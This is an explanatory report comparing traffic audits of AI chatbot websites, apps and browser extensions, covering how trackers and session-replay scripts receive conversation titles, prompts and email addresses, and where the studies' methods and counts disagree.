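*Leaky Forms* shows how much such definitions matter. When Senol and colleagues crawled from Europe, 4,395 sites sent the email address out of the browser before the form was submitted. Of these, 2,633 sent it to a third party and 1,844 to a tracker. Some of the remaining sites may have been checking whether the address already had an account. The researchers identified 41 tracker domains that were on none of the blocklists they used, which raised the number of European sites with leaks by 13.4%.

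The lists apply different tests. Disconnect defines tracking as collecting data about a user or device across sites the collector does not own, and keeping, using or sharing that data. But it may also list a company that is well placed to track people, even if Disconnect cannot confirm that the company does so. Tracker Radar includes some third-party domains that have nothing to do with tracking. An auditor who treats every entry on either list as a proven tracker will overstate how much tracking the audit has confirmed.

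### Counting requests, domains and owners

The five requests from Lark's page can now be labelled:

| Request | Owner | Recipient's label | Seeded value found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to larkchat.example | Lark's vendor | First party | Prompt |
| Title to google-analytics.com | Google | Third party, analytics | Title (content exposure) |
| File from larkstatic.example | Lark's vendor | Platform party | None |
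| Page recording to clarity.ms | Microsoft | Third party, session replay | Prompt and reply (content exposure) |
| Hash to analytics.tiktok.com | TikTok | Third party, advertising | Email address (identity exposure) |

The browser made five requests to five domains with four owners. Three of the requests went to third parties. Google and Microsoft received content, and TikTok received an identifier.

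Suppose the auditor stays on the page for another minute. Clarity's script sends 20 more pieces of the recording, and an advertising script contacts doubleclick.net once. Third-party requests rise from three to 24, and third-party domains from three to four. The number of third-party owners stays at three, because Google, which owns doubleclick.net, was already counted. The auditor could therefore report an eightfold increase in tracking by counting requests, or no increase by counting owners.

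In real recordings, the count also depends on whether one counts requests, domains or companies. Bekos and colleagues found an average of 540 requests per prompt, 118 of which went to trackers. An average session involved 13 tracker domains, and four companies received more than 70% of the tracker traffic. The chatbot You.com sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the user's words for each prompt. Google received the same text each time, so that number reflects how often its scripts sent reports. Jazlan and colleagues counted 47 third-party owners across 20 chatbots, but 178 pairs of a chatbot and a third-party domain.

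Counting owners best shows how many companies could have learned about a conversation. Developers need the domains to block the traffic, and request counts mainly help to find scripts that send requests unusually often. Two audits that use different units are not directly comparable, even if they tested the same chatbots.

### When the vendor owns the tracker

If Google bought Lark, Google Analytics would become a platform party and the number of third-party owners would fall from three to two, even though the browser would still send the same title to the same address.

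Jazlan and colleagues recorded Google's chatbot, Gemini, sending the page's title, which contained the prompt or a word from it, to Google Analytics. Gemini still scored zero third parties because Google owns both services. The chatbot Kimi also sent Google a title drawn from the prompt, through DoubleClick, but this counted as a third-party exposure because another company, Moonshot, runs Kimi.

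The rule makes sense because Google already receives every Gemini prompt as the vendor, so sending the title to Google Analytics reveals nothing to another company. But a user may also care whether a conversation reaches an analytics system, where different staff may see it or Google may keep it for longer. A count of third parties does not measure this. It also favours large companies, since a small vendor that hires an analytics service scores worse than a conglomerate that owns one.

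Jazlan and colleagues address this by describing platform-party traffic separately, which lets readers distinguish Gemini from Duck.ai. Both scored zero, but Duck.ai contacted only DuckDuckGo's own domains. This separation still depends on the address, so it does not reveal a tracker that receives data through the vendor's own domain.

### Permitted, contacted, sent and used

People use the word "leak" for several claims that need different evidence. In Lark's case, it might mean that the site permits its pages to contact TikTok, that a page did contact TikTok, that TikTok received the email hash, or that TikTok used it.

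A Content Security Policy lists the domains a page is permitted to contact. It arrives with the page, so an auditor can read it without typing a prompt. It can include suppliers of fonts or payment services, as well as companies whose tools the vendor no longer uses. Bekos and colleagues counted 56 third-party domains in Claude's policy, but this does not mean that Claude shares data with 56 companies, because a listed domain may receive nothing and several domains can belong to one company.

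The auditor needs a recorded request to show that the browser contacted a third party. That contact gives the third party at least an IP address and the time, and often the address of the site. To show that the browser also sent content, the auditor has to find a seeded value in the request, such as the title in Lark's request to Google Analytics. Google could have stored that title, but the recording does not show whether it did.

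Evidence that a recipient used the data has to come from outside the recorded traffic. TikTok's documentation describes what the company generally does with hashed addresses, including adding people to the audiences that advertisers target, but it cannot confirm what happened to a particular hash. The emails that Senol and colleagues received are stronger evidence, because the researchers had typed each address into only one site and had never submitted the form.

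Investigators with legal powers can also obtain a company's internal records. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (FTC staff, 2024) describes a case that the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. The agency alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would match the hashes to people, and that Facebook used the information to target advertisements at people seeking counselling. A recording of BetterHelp's traffic could have shown the hashes leaving the browser, but not what BetterHelp knew or how Facebook chose its advertisements.

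## What have traffic audits of AI browser extensions found?

Vekaria and colleagues presented the main traffic audit of AI browser extensions at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. It covers nine Chrome extensions: Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, HARPA AI, TinaMind and Copilot. An earlier preprint included a tenth, Wiseone. Most of the extensions sent their vendors the contents of pages the user asked about, including medical records. Five also sent data to analytics services (Google Analytics or Mixpanel). The preprint gives results for each site and each extension, but its text and tables disagree in several places.

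### How an extension reads a page

A Chrome extension that works on web pages usually has two parts. A content script runs inside the pages the user opens and can read what they display, as well as text typed into a form but not yet submitted. A background service worker runs outside any page. Chrome starts it when a relevant event occurs, such as a click on the extension's icon, and stops it when it is idle. The two parts pass messages to each other.

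Suppose a patient logs in to a hospital's website, opens the record of a recent visit and asks an AI extension to summarise it. The content script copies the text of the record and passes it to the service worker, which sends it to the vendor's server along with the patient's request. The extension then displays the summary beside the page. The hospital's login and encryption do not prevent this, because the browser has already decrypted the record to show it.

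Vekaria's team recognised the service worker's requests by the extension's identifier in their Origin header. Requests from a content script are harder to attribute because, in current versions of Chrome, they carry the origin of the page the script runs in. A request an extension makes from inside the hospital's page can therefore look like one of the hospital's own.

According to the preprint, MaxAI contacted Mixpanel both from its service worker and from a script it had inserted into the page. An auditor who relied on the header alone could have attributed the script's requests to the website. Loading the same page with and without the extension would help show which requests the extension caused.

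### Twenty sites, a summary and a question

The researchers tested one popular example of each of ten kinds of public site and ten kinds of private site, which require a login. The public sites included CNN, Wikipedia and Amazon. The private sites included a university health portal, Gmail, Facebook, Slack, Chase bank and the website of the IRS, the US tax authority. The researchers used their own accounts on the private sites, so the extensions were handling real personal records.

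For each test, Vekaria and colleagues opened a fresh browser profile, sent its traffic through mitmproxy, installed the extension and signed in. They then went to the chosen page, using the same clicks each time, and asked the assistant to summarise it. Finally, they asked a follow-up question about something on the page, such as the patient's diagnosis on the health portal, to test whether the assistant would recognise the material as sensitive and decline to answer. The preprint reports 200 of these tests, 20 for each of its ten extensions.

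The researchers asked for help in every test, so the results do not show extensions copying pages while the user is only reading. The preprint found no extension that monitored scrolling, clicks or navigation when it was not in use. However, Sider and Copilot responded automatically to every Google search, and Monica, Merlin and ChatGPT for Google sometimes did. People using these extensions could therefore send a search to an AI company without choosing to consult an assistant.

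### What the vendors received

According to the preprint, HARPA AI collected the most, taking the complete HTML of the page on all 20 sites. HTML, the code that describes a page, can contain links and text that are not on the screen. Merlin, MaxAI, ChatGPT for Google and Monica also extracted page contents on every site. TinaMind took only what was visible on the screen, and often missed some of that. The preprint's conclusion lists Copilot as also collecting complete pages, but the results section lists only HARPA.

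The material included diagnoses and medical histories, email threads, private messages and students' grades. According to the preprint, only Merlin also collected what users typed into forms. Vekaria and colleagues found that, on the IRS website, it sent its vendor the social security number entered in a form. A summary of the page would not normally need that number, so the usual defence that an assistant has to read a page to discuss it does not justify collecting the number.

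Most of the extensions gave incomplete or wrong answers about the pages on Netflix, the dating service Tinder and the bank Chase. The preprint says in one place that this suggests they handle private sites with care. Elsewhere it says the extensions failed to read the pages' "shadow" elements, a part of the page structure that is stored separately. If that is the reason, users' bank details were safer because of a technical shortcoming that the vendor could fix in the next version. The text also says that all the assistants struggled on these sites, but the table lists Monica and HARPA as giving a detailed answer on Tinder.

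Some extensions sent more than the current page. Merlin sent its vendor the top ten Google results for a search, with their addresses and the text Google displayed. According to the preprint's text, Sider and Monica also collected search results, but the table marks Sider as sending none. HARPA and Copilot kept the user's entire chat history in a database inside the browser. According to the text, both sent the whole history with every new query, but according to the table, HARPA left it out when summarising a page.

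The preprint's results for MaxAI are the hardest to reconcile. According to the text, MaxAI extracted the contents of all 20 pages, but in a table from a separate experiment, it sent page addresses but no page content, even when asked for a summary. The vendor's server might have fetched the pages from those addresses, but the preprint doesn't include this explanation.

Perplexity's extension sent its vendor the address of the page, and the vendor's server downloaded a copy. Vekaria and colleagues inferred the download from the traffic, because the server's reply gave the location of an uploaded file. They explain that the server is not logged in as the user, so on a private site it receives only what a stranger would see. They judged Perplexity the most private assistant in the study, but it can't summarise users' medical records or bank statements.

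Even when the server fetches the page, the vendor still learns which page the user was on, and the address alone can be revealing. Some private documents can also be opened by anyone who has the address, so the server could download those too. Wiseone, the extension missing from the published version, instead asked for the user's consent on each new site.

The preprint calls the collection of medical and student records a clear violation of two US laws, HIPAA and FERPA, but the traffic can't establish that. HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and FERPA binds schools that receive federal money. When a patient or student chooses to install an extension, the company behind it usually belongs to none of these groups, so other privacy laws are more likely to apply.

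### What reached Google and Mixpanel

Vekaria and colleagues list five extensions that sent data to analytics companies:

| Extension | Recipient | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Google Analytics | The user's queries, and identifiers |
| Sider | Google Analytics | Identifiers |
| TinaMind | Google Analytics | Identifiers |
| HARPA AI | Mixpanel | Page addresses and records of use |
| MaxAI | Mixpanel | Page addresses and records of use |

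Merlin's case is the most serious because Google received the text of users' queries. The extension's service worker contained a Google Analytics script, so a query could reach Google from any site where someone used Merlin, even if the site didn't use Google Analytics.

According to the published list, Sider and Merlin sent chat identifiers to Google, but the preprint's results section describes these as user identifiers. Even without containing a name, a chat identifier can be used to track the messages of one conversation, and a user identifier can be used to connect all of a person's conversations.

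TinaMind sent its identifiers to analytics.google.com, while Sider and Merlin used google-analytics.com. Google owns both domains, but a browser can attach google.com cookies only to requests for the first, because it is part of google.com. If the user is signed in to Google, those cookies could link the chat to the user's Google account. The preprint warns that a developer could use this to target advertisements based on people's chats. The recorded requests show that TinaMind sent identifiers that could be used this way, but not that anyone received an advertisement because of them.

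HARPA and MaxAI sent Mixpanel the addresses of the user's current page and the page before it. The preprint also lists event names such as "page_view" and "chat_ask", which were sent with the time and identifiers for the chat and session. Mixpanel could tell from a series of these records which pages a person was reading when they used the assistant. Mixpanel also sells session replay, and Vekaria and colleagues describe it as a company that records everything a user does on the screen. But the requests described in the preprint contain addresses and events, so they are not evidence that either extension was recording the screen.

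Counting the outside companies each extension contacted would have hidden these differences. ChatGPT for Google contacted at least two third parties, but neither was a tracker. It contacted OpenAI through accounts that users had linked for that purpose, and Monica's website for a logo. Merlin sent users' questions to an analytics company, which would add only one third party to its count.

### Did the assistants remember the user?

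The researchers also tested whether the vendors used the data they received to build profiles. They invented a rich man in his thirties from Southern California who liked horse riding, and revealed his location, age, gender, wealth and interests in three tests. In the search test, they typed statements such as "I live in Beverly Hills" into Google, or into the assistant's chat if it did not respond to the search. In the browsing test, they visited ten web pages, two for each attribute, without using the assistant. In the summary test, they visited the same pages and asked the assistant to summarise each one.

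After each test, the researchers told the assistant to act as an investigator and answer only "yes" or "no" to five questions, such as "Am I rich?" They then asked it to suggest three holiday activities and counted the answer as personalised if at least one involved horses. They asked first in the same tab and then in a new one, to see whether the assistant carried information between tabs. According to the preprint, they ran everything three times and reported the majority answer.

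In the control condition, the researchers asked the same questions without first revealing anything, so any "yes" had to come from a guess or from the questions themselves.

Vekaria and colleagues report in their published paper that Monica and Sider profiled the user on all five attributes, both in the same tab and in a new one. HARPA personalised its answers only in the same tab. They found no strong evidence of profiling by Perplexity or TinaMind. The preprint also grouped ChatGPT for Google and Copilot with Monica and Sider.

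Monica's answers, as the preprint's table gives them, show how much depends on the control:

| What the researchers did first | Location | Age | Gender | Wealth | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stated the attributes in searches | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visited ten revealing pages | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Visited and summarised the pages | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

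Monica's answers described the user as born in the 1980s and fond of equestrian sports before anyone had told it so. Visiting or summarising the ten pages changed none of its answers, but the searches changed those about location, gender and wealth. This is reasonable evidence that Monica retained what the user had said about himself, but not that it inferred a profile from his browsing, which would be more worrying.

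The holiday question has a similar weakness. The researchers sensibly chose an unusual interest, since few assistants would recommend polo to a stranger, but they first asked "Do I like Equestrian Sports?", which could have introduced the idea. Monica and Sider both suggested activities with horses in the control condition, where only the researchers' questions had mentioned them. The researchers acknowledge that the two assistants may have taken the questions as facts about the user. They also write that no other extension gave positive answers in the control, but their table lists one "yes" each from ChatGPT for Google and Merlin, in a new tab.

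Even a correct answer in a new tab does not establish that the vendor holds a profile. Copilot stored the chat history in the user's browser and sent it with each query, so the answer could have come from the request itself. In the browsing test, an assistant may also have had access to the page that was still open. The correct answer to all five questions was "yes", so an assistant that tended to answer "yes" would do well without retaining any information about the user.

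Wrong answers and refusals are no more reliable as evidence of what a company stores. The researchers received a reply from Perplexity stating that it did not retain information from earlier conversations. A language model can generate that reply regardless of what the company stores, and the company could keep a detailed advertising profile without ever giving the model access to it.

Recorded traffic can improve the test. If the new tab's request contains the earlier statement, the browser supplied it. If the request contains only an account identifier and the new question, but the reply correctly gives a detail that the model does not guess in the control, the vendor must have kept the information. A random fact, such as an invented pet's name, would work better than a yes-or-no question because the model is unlikely to guess it. Even so, this would show only that the vendor kept part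 of a conversation, which may be an ordinary memory feature that the user wanted.

### What the extensions had declared

Google requires developers to fill in a standard form stating what data an extension collects, and their answers appear in the Chrome Web Store. According to the answers listed in the preprint, only Sider and HARPA declared that they collected website content, although Monica, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, TinaMind and Copilot also sent page content during the tests. None of the nine extensions had ticked the form's category for health information, although some of them sent pages from the health portal.

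Perplexity declared that it collected no data, but its extension sent the user's queries and page addresses to the company's server. The researchers considered Perplexity the most private assistant, yet its declaration was one of the least accurate. A user who reads "no data" would hardly expect the extension to send anything. A vendor might reply that "collecting" data means keeping it and that it deletes each page after answering, but the traffic cannot show whether it does.

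HARPA AI's statements were also inconsistent with each other. It wrote in its store listing that it "keeps your data local" and does not send it to its own servers, but on the standard form it declared that it handles personally identifiable information, web history, user activity and website content. The audit's findings match the form, and the preprint reports instructions to the language model that included the user's name and location in plain text. Vekaria and colleagues note that extension stores do not vet these assistants strictly, so a listing mostly reflects what the developer claims.

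### Extensions that collect chatbot conversations

All nine assistants had some reason to receive the user's words, but other extensions have copied people's chatbot conversations while offering an unrelated service. In December 2025, Koi Security reported on Urban VPN Proxy, which promises private browsing, and three other extensions. According to The Decoder's *Security researchers catch privacy browser extensions siphoning AI chats and selling them*, Urban VPN Proxy alone had 6 million users on Chrome and 1.3 million on Microsoft Edge. The other three, 1ClickVPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker, brought the total to about 8 million.

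The extensions intercepted conversations with eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and sent them to Urban VPN's servers. They did this even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extensions. The company's privacy policy said it shared browsing data with an affiliate, BiScience, and used AI prompts for marketing analytics, but The Decoder reports that its store listing gave a different account.

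Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge, which is meant to signal good technical practice and design. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) notes that after Koi published its findings, the extensions appeared to be gone from the Chrome Web Store but were still available in Microsoft's store.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, describes several ways an extension can do this. It can replace the function that a page uses to send requests with a version that copies each prompt before passing it on, so the chatbot works normally and the user notices nothing. The extension can also watch the page for new text, such as a reply. It can change the browser's proxy settings so that traffic passes through the attacker's server, or use Chrome's debugging tools to read replies after the browser has decrypted them. Ad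 blockers and password managers need some of the same powers, so an extension's permissions alone are not enough to tell what it is doing.

An auditor who tests ChatGPT in a clean browser will not find any of this, because neither ChatGPT nor its trackers are involved. The auditor has to install the suspect extension, type a seeded prompt into a chatbot and look for that prompt in the extension's own requests. Urban VPN's extension would send the prompt to its own maker, so the third-party count would be zero if the maker were treated as the first party. The recording would also not show any transfer from Urban VPN's servers to BiScience.

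The date of the test also matters. Koi found that the collection began with an automatic update in July 2025, so an audit of the extension in June would not have found it. An audit needs to state which version it tested, as the preprint does for each of its ten extensions.

Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, searched 5,551 AI-themed extensions that had appeared in the Chrome Web Store over nine months for malicious behaviour. They describe some that imitate popular AI models while secretly sending out sensitive data or redirecting the user's traffic to an attacker's domain.

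Other developers disclose that they sell user data. *Extension Developers Sell The Data of At Least 6.5 Million Users*, by the browser security company LayerX, identified 82 extensions whose privacy policies admit to it. The count excludes workplace security tools, ordinary advertising disclosures and services that pay users for their data. These policies show what developers say they may do, and LayerX did not limit its search to chatbot conversations. Seven of the 82 were no longer in the Chrome Web Store, but LayerX warns that an extension can remain active in browsers after the store removes it.

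## What have traffic audits of chatbot websites and apps found?

Most chatbot websites load analytics or advertising scripts, which can send conversation data to outside companies even if the browser has no extensions. Three research teams measured this in 2026. Jazlan and colleagues tested 20 chatbot websites, Bekos and colleagues tested 42, and Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, tested nine well-known assistants on the web and eight as Android apps. In each sample, about half or more of the websites sent outside companies data from the conversation. This was usually its web address, identifier or title, and less often the words the user had typed.

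| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 20 websites | 42 websites, 17 of them for education, health or legal questions | Nine websites and eight Android apps |
| Dates | Around April 2026 | 6–20 May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Prompts | One, about a pregnancy test | Two per platform, one ordinary and one sensitive | Health questions |
| Cookie banners | Not studied | Always accepted | Ignored, rejected or accepted |
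| Main results | 17 contacted third parties, 15 sent conversation addresses or identifiers, three sent readable conversation text | 21 sent titles to trackers, nine sent complete prompts | Six websites and three apps sent data drawn from conversations |

Most of Oliveira's team work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. In May 2026, researchers there also published LeakyLM, a preliminary report on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. It drew more criticism than the later paper by Oliveira's team.

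### Addresses, titles and whole conversations

In Jazlan and colleagues' test, 17 chatbots contacted at least one third party. All 17 contacted an analytics company, and 12 contacted an advertising company. SeaArt, an image and role-play service, contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session, including Amazon, Meta, Pinterest and Yandex.

The most common exposure was the conversation's address or identifier, which reached 29 destinations in all. According to the paper's text, 15 chatbots sent the address, but its summary table marks only ten as sending the address and 15 as sending an identifier. The 15 include Gemini, which the researchers elsewhere describe as contacting no third party, and without it the count would be 14.

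Three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a session replay service. Clarity received the exact prompt and parts of the answer, such as ChatOn's advice about which pharmacies sell pregnancy tests. Microsoft's Copilot also used Clarity, through Copilot's own domain, but the researchers found only message identifiers in that traffic.

Bekos and colleagues found that 13 of 25 general-purpose chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers, and four of them also sent complete prompts. They report that eight of 17 specialised chatbots sent titles and five sent prompts. However, the eight include iAsk twice, once as a study tool and once in its "companion" mode for emotional support, while the 17 include it once. If iAsk is counted once throughout, 20 of the 42 platforms across both groups sent titles and eight sent prompts.

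The specialised chatbots sent 39.7% of their requests to trackers, compared with 22% for the general-purpose ones. Education platforms had the most tracker requests, and 24% of these contained a title, prompt or email address, compared with 9% for legal platforms and 3% for health platforms. These differences are weak evidence about each field as a whole, because one research tool, SciSpace, sent about 80% of the education group's requests that leaked such data.

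A low rate could still include something very personal. One prompt that reached a tracker began, "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". In the results table, iAsk's companion mode was the only health service that sent conversation text. The researchers describe legal chatbots sending prompts about the user's immigration status, but the table lists only titles, not prompts, as sent by the two legal services that leaked.

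Oliveira and colleagues studied fewer but much larger services. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that five of the nine websites sent conversation addresses to a total of nine trackers. Three sent titles to nine outside companies, including Meta and TikTok. ChatGPT and Claude sent conversation identifiers to Datadog, which monitors software performance. Anyone who knows how a chatbot builds its addresses can reconstruct a conversation's address from its identifier.

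Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* names Grok, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat as the three that sent titles. A title alone can reveal a private concern. In an example from MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026), Grok titled a question about possible symptoms "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms".

### What the Android apps sent

The apps contacted a different mix of companies from the websites. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that Oliveira and colleagues identified 44 outside organisations, including 34 advertising and tracking organisations. Fifteen of the 34 appeared only on websites, eight only in apps and 11 in both. According to MacSouverain, the apps contacted fewer advertising companies but more attribution services, which record how someone came to install an app and what they do in it.

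Three of the eight apps sent data drawn from conversations. When used without an account, Perplexity's app sent the user's prompt to Wingify, a company that helps developers compare versions of a product. Other apps sent data about the user or device instead. Cornelißen reports that Claude's app sent location coordinates and a device identifier to Sift Science, a fraud-detection service, and that Copilot's app sent the phone's advertising identifier to Adjust, an attribution company.

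Much of the apps' traffic came from web pages displayed in WebViews, browser windows built into the apps, where a page can load its usual scripts. Rijo reports that 71% of the distinct addresses the apps contacted came from WebViews, and that the share was highest for Grok, at 98%. An auditor who examines only an app's own code could miss many of the companies it contacts.

Oliveira and colleagues write that they tested the eight services that offer an Android app. But according to MacSouverain, they left out the ninth service, Gemini, because they could not extract its app's traffic. If so, the study's figure of three in eight excludes one of the two most widely installed apps in the group.

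### Why ordinary scripts collect conversations

Conversation text ends up in these requests mainly because chatbot pages put it into the title, address and visible text, which ordinary scripts collect by default. Bekos and colleagues confirmed this on nine general-purpose platforms using script logs from VisibleV8. They matched each request that contained conversation text to the script that sent it, then checked what that script had read from the page.

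| What the script read | Scripts | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| The page title, through the browser's standard title property | Google Analytics, Clarity, X, Amplitude, TikTok's pixel and others | Eight of the nine |
| The page title, by finding the title element in the page's code | Meta Pixel, TikTok's pixel | ZenoChat, Genspark, Manus, QuillBot, Writesonic |
| Visible text and the contents of forms | Clarity | ZenoChat, Writesonic, QuillBot |
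| Text and labels of items the user clicked | Amplitude, Sentry | Manus |
| The page address | Google Ads | You.com |

A tracking pixel was originally an invisible image that loaded when someone opened a page, so a company could detect the visit. Meta's and TikTok's pixels are now scripts. Meta's script sent the page's title in its requests but never used the standard title property, so an auditor who monitored only that property would have missed the title being sent.

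Clarity collects more than the others because it is designed to reconstruct what the user saw. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, it collected the prompt from the text box before the chatbot had generated a title, so a less specific title would not have protected the prompt. On Manus, Amplitude recorded the text of whatever the user clicked, so clicking an old conversation in the sidebar sent that conversation's title to Amplitude.

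You.com exposed prompts by putting them in the page address. If someone asked about a dentist, the address contained the question. Google's advertising script copied the address into its own requests, as it would on any other website. This is how Google could receive the same prompt dozens of times without reading the conversation on the page.

These findings support Bekos and colleagues' view that many of the leaks are inadvertent, but the vendor still chooses which scripts to install and how to configure them. Jazlan and colleagues suggest that vendors keep the user's words out of titles and remove conversation identifiers from the addresses that scripts report. They also recommend keeping session replay off conversation pages, or at least masking the messages and account details. Vendors could still count visits and find software errors after making these changes.

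Privacy policies often describe such tools as if they ran on an ordinary website. Bekos and colleagues found policies that mentioned page views and clicks but not that a page view could include a summary of the conversation. Jazlan and colleagues found that the policies of ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some outside recipients but omitted Clarity, which received the conversation itself. Claude's and OpenRouter's policies named a broad range of the companies present on their sites.

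### From a conversation title to a named person

A conversation title is more sensitive when the recipient also knows who asked the question. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that sent conversation text in Bekos and colleagues' test, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, in plain form or as a hash. Eight of those 11 sent both the email address and the conversation text to the same company.

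The researchers then checked how that company could connect the two:

| How the email address and conversation arrived | General-purpose chatbots | Specialised chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| In one request | Writesonic, You.com | AI Lawyer |
| In separate requests with a shared identifier | ChatOn, DeepSeek, Manus, ZenoChat | SciSpace |
| At one company, without a shared identifier | Kimi, PolyBuzz | EduBrain, Elicit, iAsk in both modes, TheLawGPT |
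| At different companies | Character.AI, ChatGPT, QuillBot | Answer.AI |
| Conversation only, no email address | Genspark, Grok | None |

When one request contains information about both the conversation and the user, no inference is needed to link them. AI Lawyer, for example, sent the conversation's title and the user's email address together to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Writesonic sent both kinds of information to six companies.

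A shared identifier, such as a cookie sent with both requests, is almost as strong. Without one, the company might still match the requests by IP address or technical details of the browser, but with less certainty, since several people can use one connection.

For eight of the 13 chatbots, a single company had what it needed to attempt the connection, and for six the researchers observed a direct link. They did not observe any company using that link to build a profile. The "title" also varies in sensitivity. On PolyBuzz and Character.AI, it was the name of the fictional character the user was talking to, which may reveal little or a lot.

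Jazlan and colleagues found that some vendors sent account details to other companies through the normal operation of those companies' tools. Claude and Mistral used Intercom, which supplies support buttons for websites. When the chat page loaded, it sent Intercom the user's name, email address and account number, even if the user never clicked the button. Character.AI sent email addresses to Sentry, which collects error reports, and Statsig, which runs product experiments. Perplexity sent a hashed email address to Singular, a marketing company.

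On ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt, Clarity received the user's name and email address because the website displayed them on the page. Session replay can therefore expose a user's identity as well as the content of their conversations.

The type of email account may also matter. Bekos and colleagues found that 24% of requests went to trackers when they registered with Gmail, compared with 19% with another provider. But they ran only one session with each account, and they leave it to a later study to confirm the difference.

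### Why the three studies give different counts

Oliveira and colleagues found an advertising or tracking service on each of the nine assistants, while Jazlan and colleagues found no third parties on Gemini or Meta AI. The studies classify vendors' own trackers differently. According to Rijo, Oliveira and colleagues counted tracking services owned by Google, Microsoft and Meta as third parties even on those companies' own assistants. Jazlan and colleagues treated them as platform parties. Under that rule, Gemini would probably also no longer count among the three websites that sent titles in the IMDEA study.

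The studies also counted different kinds of data. Jazlan and colleagues' figure of 15 includes chatbots that sent only an identifier, while Bekos and colleagues' figure of 21 includes only those that sent a complete title or prompt. A chatbot that sends an advertiser the address of every conversation, but never a title or prompt, would count only in the first study.

How severe the results look depends on which services a study tests. The platforms that sent complete prompts in Bekos and colleagues' study were smaller general-purpose services, such as Writesonic and ZenoChat, or specialised tools. None was among the nine large assistants that Oliveira and colleagues tested. A reader could misapply the finding about complete prompts to ChatGPT or Claude.

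The studies also differed in method. Besides reopening earlier chats, Bekos and colleagues worked from the eastern United States and accepted every cookie banner, while Oliveira and colleagues worked in Spain and varied their cookie choices. A website may load different trackers in the two countries.

The studies sometimes disagree about the same service. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable prompts to Clarity. Bekos and colleagues tested all three soon afterwards, but their results list no leaked prompts for any of them. The services might have begun masking messages in the meantime. The search methods might also explain the difference, since Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the requests before searching them, and Bekos and colleagues do not describe doing so.

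The findings on Claude also conflict. Jazlan and colleagues recorded Claude sending Intercom a page title that contained a keyword from the prompt. Bekos and colleagues do not list Claude among the chatbots that sent titles. MacSouverain reports that Oliveira and colleagues saw Claude send the conversation's address but not its title. Bekos and colleagues counted only complete titles, which may explain part of the difference.

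Repeated tests would help settle such disagreements, but all three teams relied largely on single sessions. Oliveira and colleagues analysed each configuration once because the services had behaved consistently in pilot tests. Their results are reasonable evidence about the days they tested, but a website can change its scripts at any time.

### Do private modes stop the tracking?

Some chatbots offer a private or temporary chat that doesn't appear in the user's history. Jazlan and colleagues repeated their test in this mode on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity, Qwen Chat and Mistral. They found no exposure of content or identity to a third party in any private session. Five of the seven services still contacted outside companies, but the only ones left were Datadog, Google and the map provider Mapbox. The paper gives the number of services tested as seven, but the researchers' project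 website gives it as ten.

The website says the number of pairs of a chatbot and a third-party domain fell from 178 to 13 in private mode. That comparison exaggerates the effect of private mode, because the 178 pairs come from all 20 chatbots and the 13 come only from those with a private mode. SeaArt, Genspark and ChatOn, which had some of the worst exposures, did not offer one.

The researchers also started recording only after the private chat had begun. On Claude and Mistral, the ordinary chat page sent the user's name and email address to Intercom as it loaded. If a user opens that page before switching to a private chat, Intercom may already know who they are. The finding therefore does not establish that the whole visit was private.

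LeakyLM reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity transmitted conversation addresses and identifying data whether or not the user was in private or incognito mode. This conflicts with Jazlan and colleagues' results for the same four services. Different dates and recording periods could explain the conflict. Jazlan and colleagues' result is more specific, since they compared the same prompt in normal and private modes and reported which companies remained in private mode.

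Jazlan and colleagues found that the notices users see when they open a private chat mainly cover whether the vendor keeps the conversation or trains its models on it. Tracking fell substantially in private mode, even though the vendors had not promised that it would.

### What happens after a user rejects cookies

Oliveira and colleagues found that the effect of rejecting non-essential cookies varied widely between services. Rijo reports that 80.8% of third-party services remained active after rejection, and Cornelißen reports that trackers on four of the nine assistants continued to collect data. Rijo's figure includes services that may have received nothing from the conversation, so the share of leaks that continued after rejection may differ.

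MacSouverain and LeakyLM give details for individual websites:

| Service | After the user rejected non-essential cookies |
|---|---|
| Claude | Meta Pixel, Datadog and a relay to 11 advertising platforms stopped. Intercom still received the conversation's address and the user's email address. |
| Perplexity | Datadog still received conversation addresses and the user's email address. |
| Le Chat | Users had no option to refuse. Intercom received the address, title and email address. |
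| ChatGPT | LeakyLM's researchers saw Google Analytics receive the title and address from free accounts whatever the user chose. |
| Grok | MacSouverain reports that tracking of the user's own conversations stopped. LeakyLM's researchers saw Google Analytics continue. |

According to MacSouverain, Anthropic, which runs Claude, classifies Intercom as "necessary", so users can't turn it off in the banner. LeakyLM reports that Claude's page sends Intercom the current page's address about every two minutes, which would give Intercom a timed record of the conversations a user had visited. A support tool may need to identify a customer who asks for help, but it is less clear why it needs a record of each conversation when the customer has not opened the tool.

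The findings about Grok may conflict because the website changed. LeakyLM appeared at the start of May 2026, and Oliveira and colleagues ran the tests for their later paper during that month. An auditor who wants to advise Grok's users would have to repeat the test.

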